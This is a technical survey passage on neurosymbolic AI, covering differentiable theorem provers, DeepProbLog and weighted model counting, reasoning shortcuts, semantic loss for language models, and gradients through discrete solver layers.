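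The main drawback is memory use. ∂ILP stores a truth value for every possible statement, separately for every pair of candidate rules, because it defines each predicate by two rules. One example in the paper is learning which of four points can be reached from which. There are 8 candidates for the first rule and 58 for the second, which makes 464 pairs. By Evans and Grefenstette's formulas, this takes about 276,000 stored numbers. With 1,000 points it would take about 2.8 trillion, or 11 terabytes at four bytes each. Evans and Grefenstette had first tried a design that used less memory, with a weight for each rule, but it got stuck on the harder tasks.

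William Cohen's TensorLog (2016) is a faster but more restricted alternative. It represents each relation as a matrix, with a row and a column for every constant, and answers queries by multiplying matrices. As Rocktäschel and Riedel point out, it does not learn vectors for its symbols, so it cannot use the similarity between `grandpaOf` and `grandfatherOf`. They describe a rule learner based on TensorLog as more scalable than their own prover. On the medical database, that learner ranked the right answer among its top ten 70 per cent of the time, while ComplEx did so every time.

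### Sentences as predicates

All these systems need facts that are already in logical form. *NLProlog* (Weber, Minervini and colleagues, 2019) uses whole sentences as predicates, so no one has to translate them into logic. It finds the names in a text, pairs those that occur in the same sentence, and replaces each pair with placeholders. For example, "Socrates was born in Athens and his father was Sophronicus" yields a fact about Socrates and Athens with the predicate "ENT1 was born in ENT2 and his father was Sophronicus". A pretrained encoder turns the predicate into a vector, and a small trainable network adapts that vector to the task.

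A Prolog prover then searches for proofs with soft unification, which Weber and colleagues call weak unification, following work by Maria Sessa in 2002. It ignores any match below 0.5. Once it finds a proof with a score of, say, 0.8, it also abandons every partial proof that falls below 0.8, which is safe because further matches can never raise a score. The search needs no gradient. When it ends, the software computes the gradient of the best proof's score and adjusts the vectors in that proof.

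Weber and colleagues tested the system on questions that often require facts from several documents. The MedHop questions ask which drugs interact, and the WikiHop questions ask for an item's publisher, developer, country or record label. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the development data and the best result from two neural question-answering models, BiDAF and FastQA. The last two columns give the results with part of the system removed.

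| Questions | NLProlog | Best neural model | NLProlog without rules | NLProlog without the trained layer for names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedHop | 65.8 | 52.6 | 64.3 | 37.1 |
| Publisher | 83.3 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 68.5 |
| Developer | 69.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 41.4 |
| Country | 77.8 | 66.5 | 74.2 | 72.2 |
| Record label | 79.5 | 78.1 | 74.9 | 64.7 |

These figures are based on only 54 publisher questions and 29 developer questions. NLProlog also did poorly on MedHop's hidden test set, where it answered 29.3 per cent of questions correctly, 18.5 percentage points below BiDAF. Weber and colleagues could not determine why.

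The last two columns also suggest that the rules contributed little to accuracy. Removing them made no difference on two sets of questions, while removing the trained layer for names reduced accuracy on all five, usually by much more. In one proof, the system concluded that a concert hall was in Russia because the hall's vector was close to that of Saint Petersburg. Although the printed proof looks like a deduction, it shows only a similarity between two names for the step a reader would most want to check, that the hall is in Saint Petersburg.

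*NELLIE* (2022) keeps weak unification but scores each match with a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This suits deduction better than vector distance, which is the same in both directions, because implication often holds in only one. For example, "a dog barked" implies "an animal made a noise", but not the reverse.

### Why the provers missed rules

Prolog's search stays manageable largely because most attempts at unification fail. In a neural theorem prover, almost any two statements with the same number of arguments match to some degree. Rocktäschel and Riedel calculated that a rule with two conditions and a database of 1,000 facts give a million proofs, since any fact can match either condition. Only one of the million receives a gradient. To save time, they kept only the best few matches for the first condition, which makes the gradient approximate. *From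 Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also warns that the extra proof paths can make larger programs too computationally demanding to run.

Training only the best proof also often prevents the prover from learning the correct rule, as de Jong and Sha (2019) showed with artificial data in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*. They hid a known rule in each dataset and checked whether the prover could recover it. The prover recovered rules with one condition in about half of the runs, and rules with two conditions in 4 per cent or fewer. Earlier tests did not reveal this failure because they measured how well the prover predicted individual facts, which it still did much better than chance.

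De Jong and Sha explain this with an example in which anyone who has a brother has a sibling, and the data state that Emily has a brother. The prover can show that she has a sibling by using a rule or by matching `HasSibling` directly with `HasBrother`. All the vectors start at random positions. If the direct match happens to score higher, it receives the gradient, which moves its two vectors closer together and widens its lead, while the rule's vectors never move. To check this explanation, de Jong and Sha placed the rule's vectors halfway to their correct positions before training, and the recovery of two-condition rules rose from 0 to 90 per cent.

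They then changed the training so that the two best proofs of each type received a gradient, counting direct matches and proofs by rule as different types. The prover recovered 92 per cent of the two-condition rules, compared with only 14 per cent when the gradient went to the two best proofs overall or to the single best proof of each type. Three-condition rules remained difficult, with 38 per cent recovered, or 64 per cent when the three best proofs of each type received a gradient. When the data contained two hidden rules instead of one, recovery of two-condition rules fell to 47 per cent. These were easy tests, with five predicates and a template that already had the right form.

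Pasquale Minervini and colleagues tried to reduce the size of the search. The greedy provers in *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (2019) look up the facts and rules whose vectors are closest to the current goal and pursue only those. The conditional provers in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) train a network to propose suitable rules for each goal, so the prover does not have to try every rule. *Neural Theorem Provers Delineating Search Area Using RNN* (2022) also uses a network to narrow the search. Narrowing makes larger databases practical, but it does not solve the problem that de Jong and Sha found. A proof that the greedy prover leaves out gets no gradient, even if it might have become a good proof with training.

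Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) write in *ANDRE* that existing rule learners still struggle to scale to noisy and probabilistic data. Their system learns rules by gradient without templates, and uses attention, a learned weighting of its inputs, to choose each rule's conditions. With moderate noise in the labels, it recovered correct rules much more reliably than earlier differentiable systems.

### Rules as tensor equations

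Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, proposes a programming language in which logical rules and neural networks have the same form. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a matrix is a tensor with two. The relation "parent" becomes a matrix *P*, where *P*[x, y] is 1 if x is a parent of y and 0 otherwise. The grandparent rule then becomes an equation:

*G*[x, z] = H(Σ_y *P*[x, y] · *P*[y, z])

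The sum runs over every person y. For Ann and Cal, the term for Bob is 1 × 1, so the sum is positive. H is a step function that turns any positive number into 1 and leaves 0 unchanged. This is needed because two people can be linked through more than one y, which would make the sum 2 or more. Without H, this is ordinary matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network.

Domingos shows that every Datalog rule corresponds exactly to an equation of this kind, and that the same notation can express common neural networks. The gradient of such a program is also a program in the language. Exact logic is still not trainable, because the step function H has zero gradient, as a Prolog engine does. Learning through a rule therefore requires replacing H with a smooth approximation, and the results are then no longer strictly true or false. The correspondence covers only Datalog, so it leaves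 out Prolog's compound terms.

The larger claim is that tensor logic makes sound reasoning possible with learned vectors, combining the scale of neural networks with the reliability of logic. In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) report what they describe as the first empirical test of the framework. They began with exact logic, using a matrix of 1,727 parent-child links among 1,972 people in the Bible. After 74 rounds of multiplication, which took 163 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, the program had found all 33,945 ancestor-descendant pairs. Nearly all of the matrix's 3.9 million entries were zeros.

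Their other experiments used learned vectors. A model trained only on each capital's country and each country's region could infer a capital's region by multiplying the capital's vector by the matrices for the two relations. Shah and Zadrozny also tested the method on FB15k-237, a standard collection of facts about 14,541 people, places and other things. It reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.31 in predicting missing facts. When they removed some direct links from the training data and had the model infer them in two steps, it reached 0.33.

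The Bible experiment was exact but involved no learning. The experiments with learned vectors produced ranked guesses, so sound reasoning with such vectors remains a proposal. In the two-step tests, Shah and Zadrozny also specified which relations to combine, so the model did not have to search for a proof.

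## Exact logic over uncertain facts, 2018 to 2026

Soft unification and smoothed tensor equations make logic trainable by letting a match or a conclusion hold to a degree. Another group of systems keeps unification and the rules exact and puts all the uncertainty in the facts. Each fact is true with some probability, and the engine computes the probability that the query follows. The query's probability varies smoothly with the probabilities of the facts, so it has a useful gradient.

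For the blurred family record, the network gives `bob` a score of 0.51 and `rob` 0.49. An ordinary Prolog engine receives only `bob`. A probabilistic engine receives both names and finds that Eve is Ann's grandchild if the name is `rob`, so the correct answer has a probability of 0.49. Raising the score of `rob` to 0.491 raises this probability by the same amount, so the network can learn.

### Adding up possible worlds

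Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, connected neural networks to ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts can carry probabilities. They explain ProbLog with a program about a burglar alarm:

```
0.2::earthquake.
0.1::burglary.
0.5::hears_alarm(mary).
alarm :- earthquake.
alarm :- burglary.
calls(mary) :- alarm, hears_alarm(mary).
```

Each of the three uncertain facts is true or false independently of the others, which gives eight possible worlds. Mary calls in three of them. She hears the alarm after an earthquake alone (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09), after a burglary alone (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04), or after both (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01). The probability of the query is their sum, 0.14. Adding the probabilities of the two proofs instead would give 0.15, because it would count the world with both an earthquake and a burglary twice.

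Adding up the probabilities of all the truth assignments that make a formula true is known as weighted model counting. ProbLog does this without listing every world:

1. It collects all the facts and rules that bear on the query, filling in the variables. Unlike Prolog, it cannot stop at the first proof.
2. It turns them into a propositional formula. Here, Mary calls if she hears the alarm and there is a burglary or an earthquake.
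3. It compiles the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" nodes, arranged so that the alternatives under an "or" can never be true together. For example, "burglary or earthquake" becomes "earthquake, or else burglary without an earthquake".
4. It works up through the circuit, multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or". This gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 for the alarm and 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 for the call.

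Each node can also store the derivatives of its value, which the engine combines using the usual rules for sums and products. The derivative of the answer is 0.45 with respect to the probability of an earthquake and 0.4 with respect to the probability of a burglary. The engine doesn't have to differentiate the search for proofs, because all the arithmetic takes place in the finished circuit.

### Learning digits from their sums

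DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply the probabilities. In the main example, a network looks at an image of a handwritten digit and gives a probability to each value from 0 to 9. The engine treats these ten numbers as the probabilities of ten facts, exactly one of which is true. The rest of the program is a single rule:

```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.
```

X and Y are images, and Z is the sum of the digits they show. The training data contain pairs of images with their sums, but no labels for individual images.

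Suppose that only 0 and 1 are possible. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 for 0 and 0.2 for 1, and the second image 0.3 for 0 and 0.7 for 1. If the label is 1, there are two proofs, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, and they cannot both be true:

P(sum = 1) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The probability of the correct sum has a derivative of 0.7 with respect to the probability that the first image is a 0, because 0.7 is the number that multiplies it. The derivative with respect to the probability that the image is a 1 is 0.3. Since these two probabilities must add up to 1, training moves some probability from the digit 1 to the digit 0. Moving 0.01 raises the probability of the correct sum to 0.624.

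This one example only strengthens the reading that the network already rated most probable. If the first image is really a 1, the correction has to come from other pairs. For example, a sum of 0 has only one proof, 0 + 0, so it directly labels both images.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary image network that had to choose among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and scored higher on new images. A second ordinary network, which processed each image separately, did better than the first but worse than DeepProbLog. With a small change to the program, DeepProbLog could also train on single digits and then add three-digit numbers, though somewhat less accurately because more digits had to be right. The ordinary network could not take inputs of a different length.

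In another test, the program contained a sorting procedure that was complete except for the decision whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. A network learned to make that decision from examples of sorted lists. After training on lists of two to six numbers, it sorted lists of 64 without error. An earlier system based on the programming language Forth also sorted the long lists without error after training on lists of two or three numbers, but its accuracy on them was 21 per cent after training on lists of four.

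In one test, four networks read a short arithmetic word problem containing three numbers and chose the order of the numbers, the first operation, whether to swap the intermediate result with the remaining number, and the last operation. The program then did the arithmetic. DeepProbLog answered 96 to 97 per cent of the problems correctly, about the same as the Forth system. Every problem fitted the same plan, so the networks had only a few choices to make, whereas CHILL had to build a whole query.

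### The cost of counting

The alarm example has eight possible worlds, but thirty uncertain facts produce more than a billion. A circuit helps when many worlds share subcalculations, although for some formulas the circuit itself becomes enormous. Weighted model counting is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as the problem SAT solvers address.

Training needs only the gradient, but *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) proves that computing it exactly is no easier than computing the query's probability. The derivative with respect to a fact equals the probability of the query when the fact is true minus its probability when the fact is false. In the alarm program, Mary calls with probability 0.5 if there is an earthquake and 0.05 if there is none, so the derivative with respect to the earthquake fact is 0.45. A derivative can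 therefore be computed from two counts, and a count can be computed from a derivative, so computing the exact gradient is also #P-complete.

Gradient descent can use approximate gradients, but Maene and colleagues show that approximating them with a guaranteed bound on the relative error is still NP-hard. The obvious method is to sample random worlds from the network's probabilities and check whether the query holds in each. In one of their examples, the query is 1720 + 2196 = 3916, with the two addends given as eight digit images. If an untrained network gives every digit the same probability, there are 100 million equally likely readings of the images. Only 3,917 of them add up to 3916, so about one sample in 25,500 is useful.

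Sampling gets easier as the network learns to put most of the probability on a few readings. In a training run on four-digit addition, the sampled gradient became a good approximation after about 700 steps. Maene and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes good in general once nearly all of the probability is on one partial assignment that guarantees the query is true. Training may never reach that point, because in the worst case the share of facts that the network can still have wrong at that point shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* facts.

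They also propose an estimator that samples only worlds in which the query holds. The number of samples it needs does not grow with the size of the formula, but drawing them takes repeated calls to a SAT solver. The table compares several methods on formulas from three years of an annual model-counting competition. The score is 1 if the estimated gradient points in the same direction as the exact one and 0 if the two are unrelated.

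| Method | Average score, lowest and highest of the three years |
|---|---|
| Sampling worlds in which the query holds | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| Fuzzy logic that multiplies truth values | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Fuzzy logic that takes the minimum | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| Sampling any world, 10,000 samples | 0.00 to 0.04 |

Taking the minimum does poorly because, as in neural theorem provers, only one fact receives a gradient. In a second experiment, Maene and colleagues used the fast approximations to train on formulas with fewer than 1,000 variables, which exact solvers handle easily. None of the approximations succeeded consistently.

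### Fewer proofs, or a circuit that lasts

*Scallop* (2023) describes a language based on Datalog that reduces computation by keeping only the *k* most probable proofs of each conclusion and applying weighted model counting to those. The user can raise *k* for accuracy or lower it for speed. If two digits add up to 8, there are nine possible readings, from 0 + 8 to 8 + 0, and with *k* = 3 the engine drops six of them. If the correct reading is among those six, it gets no gradient from that example. This is a milder form of the problem that de Jong and Sha found in neural theorem provers, which trained only the best proof.

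Some problems remain unmanageable even when a system keeps fewer proofs. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) reports that Scallop was 90.9 per cent accurate at adding two four-digit numbers but ran out of time on fifteen-digit numbers. DeepSoftLog, an exact system, reached 77.1 per cent on the fifteen-digit task, a score that requires about 99 per cent accuracy on each of the 30 images. The hardness results concern the worst case, and addition is much easier because a program can work through the columns one at a time and pass on only the carry.

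A circuit also has to be compiled only once, because its shape depends on the rules and the query, while training changes only the probabilities that go into it. XLOG, the engine built by Dubrovin and colleagues, therefore keeps its circuits in GPU memory. On digit addition with 512 images, the first pass through the data took 71.7 seconds and each later pass about 0.25 seconds. Over three passes, keeping the circuits made training 2.74 times faster on average than recompiling them for each pass, and the advantage grows with more passes.

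Much of XLOG's initial delay comes from using a SAT solver to prove that each circuit is equivalent to the formula it was compiled from, a check that other engines omit. In a separate test, this proof took about 99 per cent of the compilation time.

Trained on 20,000 images, XLOG reached 95.6 per cent accuracy on digit addition and Scallop reached 94.7 per cent. Dubrovin and colleagues do not claim that XLOG trains faster than Scallop, because Scallop's speed varied unpredictably with the number of processor cores. On five small probabilistic programs, XLOG took 45 to 100 times as long per query as the current version of ProbLog, which runs on an ordinary processor. XLOG rejects terms of unlimited size, so it accepts only finite lists and cannot run every Prolog program.

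### Right answers from wrong symbols

A faster engine does not help if the training data do not determine what the symbols mean. Suppose the two images show only 0s and 1s, and the label is true when the digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every label right, so more examples of the same kind cannot correct it. A wrong assignment of meanings to symbols that still yields right final answers is called a reasoning shortcut.

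*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with a self-driving car that must stop if the light is red or there are pedestrians on the road. The network can label pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. If an ambulance reuses this network with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will also ignore pedestrians.

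Marconato and colleagues show how to count the shortcuts in a simple setting by listing every mapping from the true symbols to the network's symbols and keeping those that give the right label for every training example. One of these is correct and the rest are shortcuts. In the task with 0s and 1s, a network that reads each image separately has four possible mappings: leave the digits alone, swap them, call everything 0, or call everything 1. The last two make the digits in every pair equal, so only the correct mapping and the swap remain. A network that reads both images together can also confuse whole pairs. Each of the four pairs then has two readings that give the right label, which makes 16 mappings, 15 of them shortcuts.

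The same count shows what the known remedies achieve:

- **Training on a second task.** If the network must also produce the sum, the swap fails, because it turns 0 + 0 into 1 + 1.
- **Labelling some of the symbols.** A few images marked as 0 or 1 rule out the swap, but someone has to provide the labels.
- **Requiring the network to reconstruct the image from its symbols.** This prevents it from giving two different digits the same symbol. The swap survives, since it keeps the digits apart.
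- **Restricting the network's structure.** Reading each image separately reduces the 15 shortcuts to one.
- **Adding rules.** An expert may know a further constraint that only the correct meanings satisfy, although such a constraint does not always exist.

Marconato and colleagues found no remedy for reasoning shortcuts that works in every case. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a review of the problem, includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints and gives an example with four digits and several sums in which 1 and 2 can be swapped without breaking any constraint.

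### What independent facts cannot express

If the data cannot settle which reading is correct, the network should be uncertain. A person could then label the doubtful symbols. For a pair of images showing 0 and 1, the network should give the readings (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. Most systems of this kind cannot do so, because they treat the facts as independent once the network has seen the input. If each image has a probability of 0.5 for each digit, all four readings, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), get a probability of 0.25, so the correct label "different" gets only 0.5. The network can raise this to 1 only by giving either (0, 1) or (1, 0) a probability of 1.

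van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove this for logical constraints in general. Their example is a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. With independent facts, the probability that the constraint holds is 1 − P(red) × P(green), which equals 1 only if one of the two probabilities is exactly zero. The network therefore becomes certain that one particular light is off, though the constraint provides no evidence about which.

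Assuming independence can also obstruct learning. In the task with 0s and 1s, a network can predict the label "different" perfectly by being certain that the first image is 0 and the second is 1, or the reverse. To move gradually from one solution to the other, it must at some point give both images the same probability of being 0, which limits the probability of the correct label to at most 0.5. A network that has settled on the wrong solution would therefore have to get much worse on this example before it could reach the right one.

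Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame the training data instead. They point out that the 2024 analysis considered only examples that satisfy the constraint. In their experiment, images of 0 and 1 stood for lights that were off and on. When the training data also included pairs with both lights on, labelled as violations, two independent networks learned to classify each light almost perfectly. Without these pairs, the networks classified both lights as off whatever the images showed.

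The violations help here because only one combination breaks the rule, so they show what a lit lamp looks like. The task of telling whether two digits differ also includes both kinds of label, but the swap still fits them all. The experiment shows that independence does no harm when the data determine the symbols, but the difficulty remains when they do not. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires also note that DeepProbLog can represent dependent facts if the programmer adds further variables. For example, an extra fact with a probability of 0.5 could decide between the readings (0, 1) and (1, 0). The added variables increase the computation needed for counting.

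The diffusion models of van Krieken and colleagues build the dependence into the network. Each model starts with every symbol hidden and reveals them over several steps, based on those already visible. It can reveal the first digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose the opposite value for the second. The facts are independent within each step, so the usual counting methods still apply there, but the facts are not independent overall.

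The table gives results, in per cent, for a version of digit addition designed so that the sums cannot determine the digits. Calibration error measures how much the network's confidence differs from its accuracy.

| System | Correct sums | Correct digits | Calibration error for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | 69.4 |
| Diffusion model | 99.1 | 71.2 | 4.6 |

DeepProbLog had misread most of the digits, which the scores for the sums would not have shown. The diffusion model also made mistakes, but its confidence was a much better indicator of when it was wrong. On combinations of digits absent from training, the diffusion model got 28 per cent of the sums right and DeepProbLog got 6 per cent.

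In another test, the model estimated from a picture how hard each square of a 30-by-30 map was to cross, and a standard program then computed the shortest path, which was correct 97.4 per cent of the time. When the model has no efficient circuit, it estimates its gradients by sampling, which works only if the answer divides into parts that the software can check separately, such as the squares of a path.

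### Teaching the rules to a language model

The best-known way to put logic into the training loss is the semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is the negative logarithm of the probability, computed by weighted model counting, that the network's outputs satisfy a formula. Belle and Marcus observe that semantic loss and DeepProbLog compute gradients in essentially the same way. According to *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024), the semantic loss is limited to propositional logic, whereas DeepProbLog's rules can contain variables.

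A language model makes the calculation much harder. Suppose a text of 20 tokens must contain the word "stop". If the tokens were independent, the probability of meeting this constraint would be 1 minus the product of the 20 probabilities that each token is some other word. But a language model's probability for each token depends on all the tokens before it. An exact answer could require a sum over every possible beginning of the text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 20-token texts. The circuits save work by reusing a subcalculation in many worlds, but here the numbers differ from one text to the next.

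In 2023, Kareem Ahmed, Kai-Wei Chang and Guy Van den Broeck proposed an approximation that uses a pseudo-likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of each token given all the others. This restores a product that the counting methods can handle, but van Krieken and colleagues class the approximation as a heuristic.

The problem is easier if the logic applies to whole statements instead of tokens. Suppose the rule is that every bird is an animal, and a language model gives a probability of 0.9 to "a robin is a bird" and 0.6 to "a robin is an animal". The model breaks the rule if it accepts the first statement and rejects the second. If we treat the two answers as independent, this has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the rule holds with a probability of 0.64 and the semantic loss is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45.

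Training can lower this loss by raising the model's confidence that a robin is an animal or by lowering its confidence that a robin is a bird, and the gradient does both at once. A model that classified both statements as false would be perfectly consistent but wrong, so the training data need some known facts as well as rules.

In 2024, Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned language models with a loss of this kind, using an external set of facts and rules. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* reports that the models contradicted themselves less, even after training on a limited number of facts. The method can combine several kinds of constraint, and the resulting models were more consistent on all of them. They were also more consistent on unseen facts similar in meaning to the training facts.

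A model trained this way answers without a solver, so its answers take no extra time, but nothing enforces the rules. DeepProbLog still needs its engine after training, because its network only reads digits and the program does the addition. The rules therefore apply to every new input, and a user can change them without retraining the network. The conclusions still depend on how accurately the network reads the digits.

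## Exact solvers as network layers, 2017 to 2024

DeepProbLog computes its gradient by counting all the ways a query could be true, and that count can become unmanageable. A solver layer avoids the count by taking one definite set of inputs from the network, running the solver on them, and passing on the answer. The answer is exact for those inputs, but the solver provides no useful gradient, so the training software has to supply a substitute.

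The layer can still run the exact solver in the forward pass, which computes the output and the loss. Only the backward pass needs a substitute gradient, which it takes from a smoother function.

### Differentiating the conditions for an optimum

Some solvers need no substitute. Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built a layer that solves a quadratic program, which means finding the numbers *z* that minimise a quadratic cost subject to linear equations and inequalities:

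minimise ½*z*ᵀ*Qz* + *q*ᵀ*z*, subject to *Az* = *b* and *Gz* ≤ *h*

The earlier layers can supply any of the other quantities. For example, suppose the layer must choose a single number *z* as close as possible to a target *t* but no larger than a limit *h*. This means minimising ½*z*² − *tz* with *z* ≤ *h*. At the best *z*, two equations hold:

*z* − *t* + *μ* = 0 and *μ*(*z* − *h*) = 0

Here *μ* is zero unless the limit *h* keeps *z* below *t*. If *t* is 3 and *h* is 5, *z* is 3, and raising *t* by 0.1 raises *z* by 0.1. If *t* is 7 instead, *z* stops at 5. Changing *t* slightly then has no effect on *z*, but raising *h* by 0.1 raises *z* by 0.1.

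These equations are a small case of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which every solution of a quadratic program satisfies. Amos and Kolter differentiate the conditions to get a system of linear equations for the change in *z*. Their solver does most of the computation for this system while finding the solution, so the gradient takes almost no extra time. An OptNet layer learned to solve 4-by-4 Sudoku from puzzles and their solutions, without being given the rules.

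The method fails if *z* has to be a whole number. With a target of 3.2, the best choice is 3, and it stays 3 until the target passes 3.5, then jumps to 4. The first equation no longer holds at the solution, since 3 − 3.2 is not zero and the limit is not what keeps *z* from reaching 3.2. Differentiating that equation would therefore give the wrong answer, because the true derivative is zero. Dropping the whole-number requirement would restore a useful gradient, but the layer would then return 3.2, which is not allowed.

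### A second run of the solver

Vlastelica and colleagues keep the discrete solver and get a gradient by running it twice. Their method requires the total cost that the solver minimises to have the form *w* · *y*, where *w* lists the cost of each item, such as a road, and *y* marks the chosen items with 1 and the others with 0. After the forward pass has produced *y*, the backward pass has four steps:

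1. Compute d*L*/d*y*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the solver's output.
2. Nudge the costs to *w*′ = *w* + *λ* d*L*/d*y*, where the user chooses the step size *λ*.
3. Run the solver again on *w*′ to get a second output, *y*_λ.
4. Return (*y*_λ − *y*)/*λ* as the gradient for the costs.

Suppose there are two options with costs (1.0, 1.2), and the second is the right one. The solver picks the cheaper first option, so *y* = (1, 0). The loss is 1 − *y*₂, which equals 1, and d*L*/d*y* is (0, −1). With a step of 0.5, the nudged costs are (1.0, 0.7), and the solver picks the second option. The gradient is

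[(0, 1) − (1, 0)] / 0.5 = (−2, 2)

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the first option's cost and lowers the second's. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient changes the costs to (1.2, 1.0), and the solver then selects the correct option. Nudging the original costs with a step of 0.1, however, only changes them to (1.0, 1.1). The solver selects the first option again, so the two outputs are the same and the gradient is zero.

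Vlastelica and colleagues prove that this is the exact gradient of a continuous function that stands in for the loss. In the example, the true loss jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the second option has a higher cost than the first. The substitute is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as the difference in cost grows from 0 to *λ*, and is flat beyond that. The difference here is 0.2, which is on the slope if *λ* is 0.5 and on the flat part if *λ* is 0.1. A larger *λ* can therefore correct larger errors, but it also makes the ramp differ from the true loss over a wider range. Vlastelica and colleagues recommend a nudge of about the same size as the costs. They used values of *λ* around 10 to 20 and found that the exact choice mattered little.

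The route-finding network was trained on 10,000 terrain maps from the computer game *Warcraft II*, each labelled only with its shortest path. On new 30-by-30 maps, it found a shortest path 94.0 per cent of the time. ResNet18, a standard image network with no solver, reached 95.6 per cent on the training maps and 0 per cent on new ones.

In another task, the input was the flags of 40 countries and the label was the shortest round trip through their capitals. The network had to place each capital on a globe, and a solver then computed the tour. Together they got 96.7 per cent of new tours completely right. Although the training data contained no locations, the learned positions of ten capitals in Southeast Asia and Australia matched the real map.

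### Cheaper and noisier substitutes

The oldest substitute gradient needs no second run. In the 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt trained threshold units by updating each one as if its output were equal to its input. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named this the straight-through estimator in 2013.

*Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (Sahoo, Paulus and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to solvers that minimise a cost. Its identity method returns −d*L*/d*y* as the gradient for the costs, with a minus sign because raising an option's cost makes the solver less likely to choose it. In the example with two options, the gradient is (0, 1), so gradient descent lowers the cost of the second option and leaves the first unchanged.

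Part of this gradient has no effect on the choice, since adding the same amount to both costs never changes which is lower. Subtracting the average removes this part and leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as the (−2, 2) from the second run. Sahoo and colleagues call this correction a projection. In one test, where a network had to pick the five words of a beer review that best explained its aroma rating, projection lowered the squared error, multiplied by 100, from 4.75 to 2.62.

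Sahoo and colleagues prove that enough small steps of this kind will reach a solution with a lower loss, if one exists, provided the loss is approximated by a straight line and the steps act directly on the costs. On the tour problem, the identity method matched the second-run method, and did better when the researchers added errors to the gradients or the labels. It did worse at image retrieval, where the solver ranks images by relevance. They suggest the projection approximated the set of possible rankings too crudely.

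A third approach, proposed in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020), adds random noise to the costs and averages the solver's answers. If we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each cost in the example, the solver picks the second option about 24 per cent of the time. Lowering that option's cost from 1.2 to 1.1 raises this to 36 per cent. The average therefore changes smoothly, although each answer is still a definite choice.

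*Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) gives the derivative as another average, this time of the solver's output multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise. For normal noise, this factor is proportional to the noise. The solver mostly picks the second option when the noise has lowered its cost, so the average is negative, as it should be, because a higher cost makes the solver less likely to pick that option.

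The software has to estimate these averages by sampling noise and solving each altered problem, as *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2023) explains. With few samples, the estimates vary a good deal. In the example, the solver never picks the second option in about 6 per cent of batches of ten samples, and the estimated gradient is then zero.

A related method, I-MLE, treats the solver's noisy answers as samples from a probability distribution over solutions and combines them with the second-run gradient. *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) points out that adding noise usually gives only approximate samples from complex distributions, which biases the gradient.

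Since the true gradient is zero, every useful substitute is a biased estimate of it. The methods differ in which function's gradient they use instead and how much computation this takes.

| Method | Solver runs per training example | Source of bias | Random variation | Gradient for costs (1.0, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, including straight-through | 1 | Ignores which solutions the solver allows, apart from any projection | None | (0, 1), or (−0.5, 0.5) after subtracting the average |
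| Second run | 2 | Follows a ramp of width *λ* | None | (−2, 2) if *λ* is 0.5, and (0, 0) if it is 0.1 |
| Perturbation | One per noise sample | Follows the loss smoothed by the noise | Large with few samples | About (−1.1, 1.1) on average |

The identity and second-run methods require a solver that minimises a linear objective, which a Prolog engine does not do. In the blurred family record example, the choice between `bob` and `rob` does fit this form, because the software picks the name with the better score. But both methods start from d*L*/d*y*, the effect of that choice on the loss, which depends on what the Prolog engine would derive from the other name. Neither method therefore supplies the missing gradient.

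### SATNet and the leaked labels

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) uses a logic solver for MAXSAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy as many conditions as possible, as a network layer. The conditions are the layer's weights, so the layer learns the rules during training as well as applying them.

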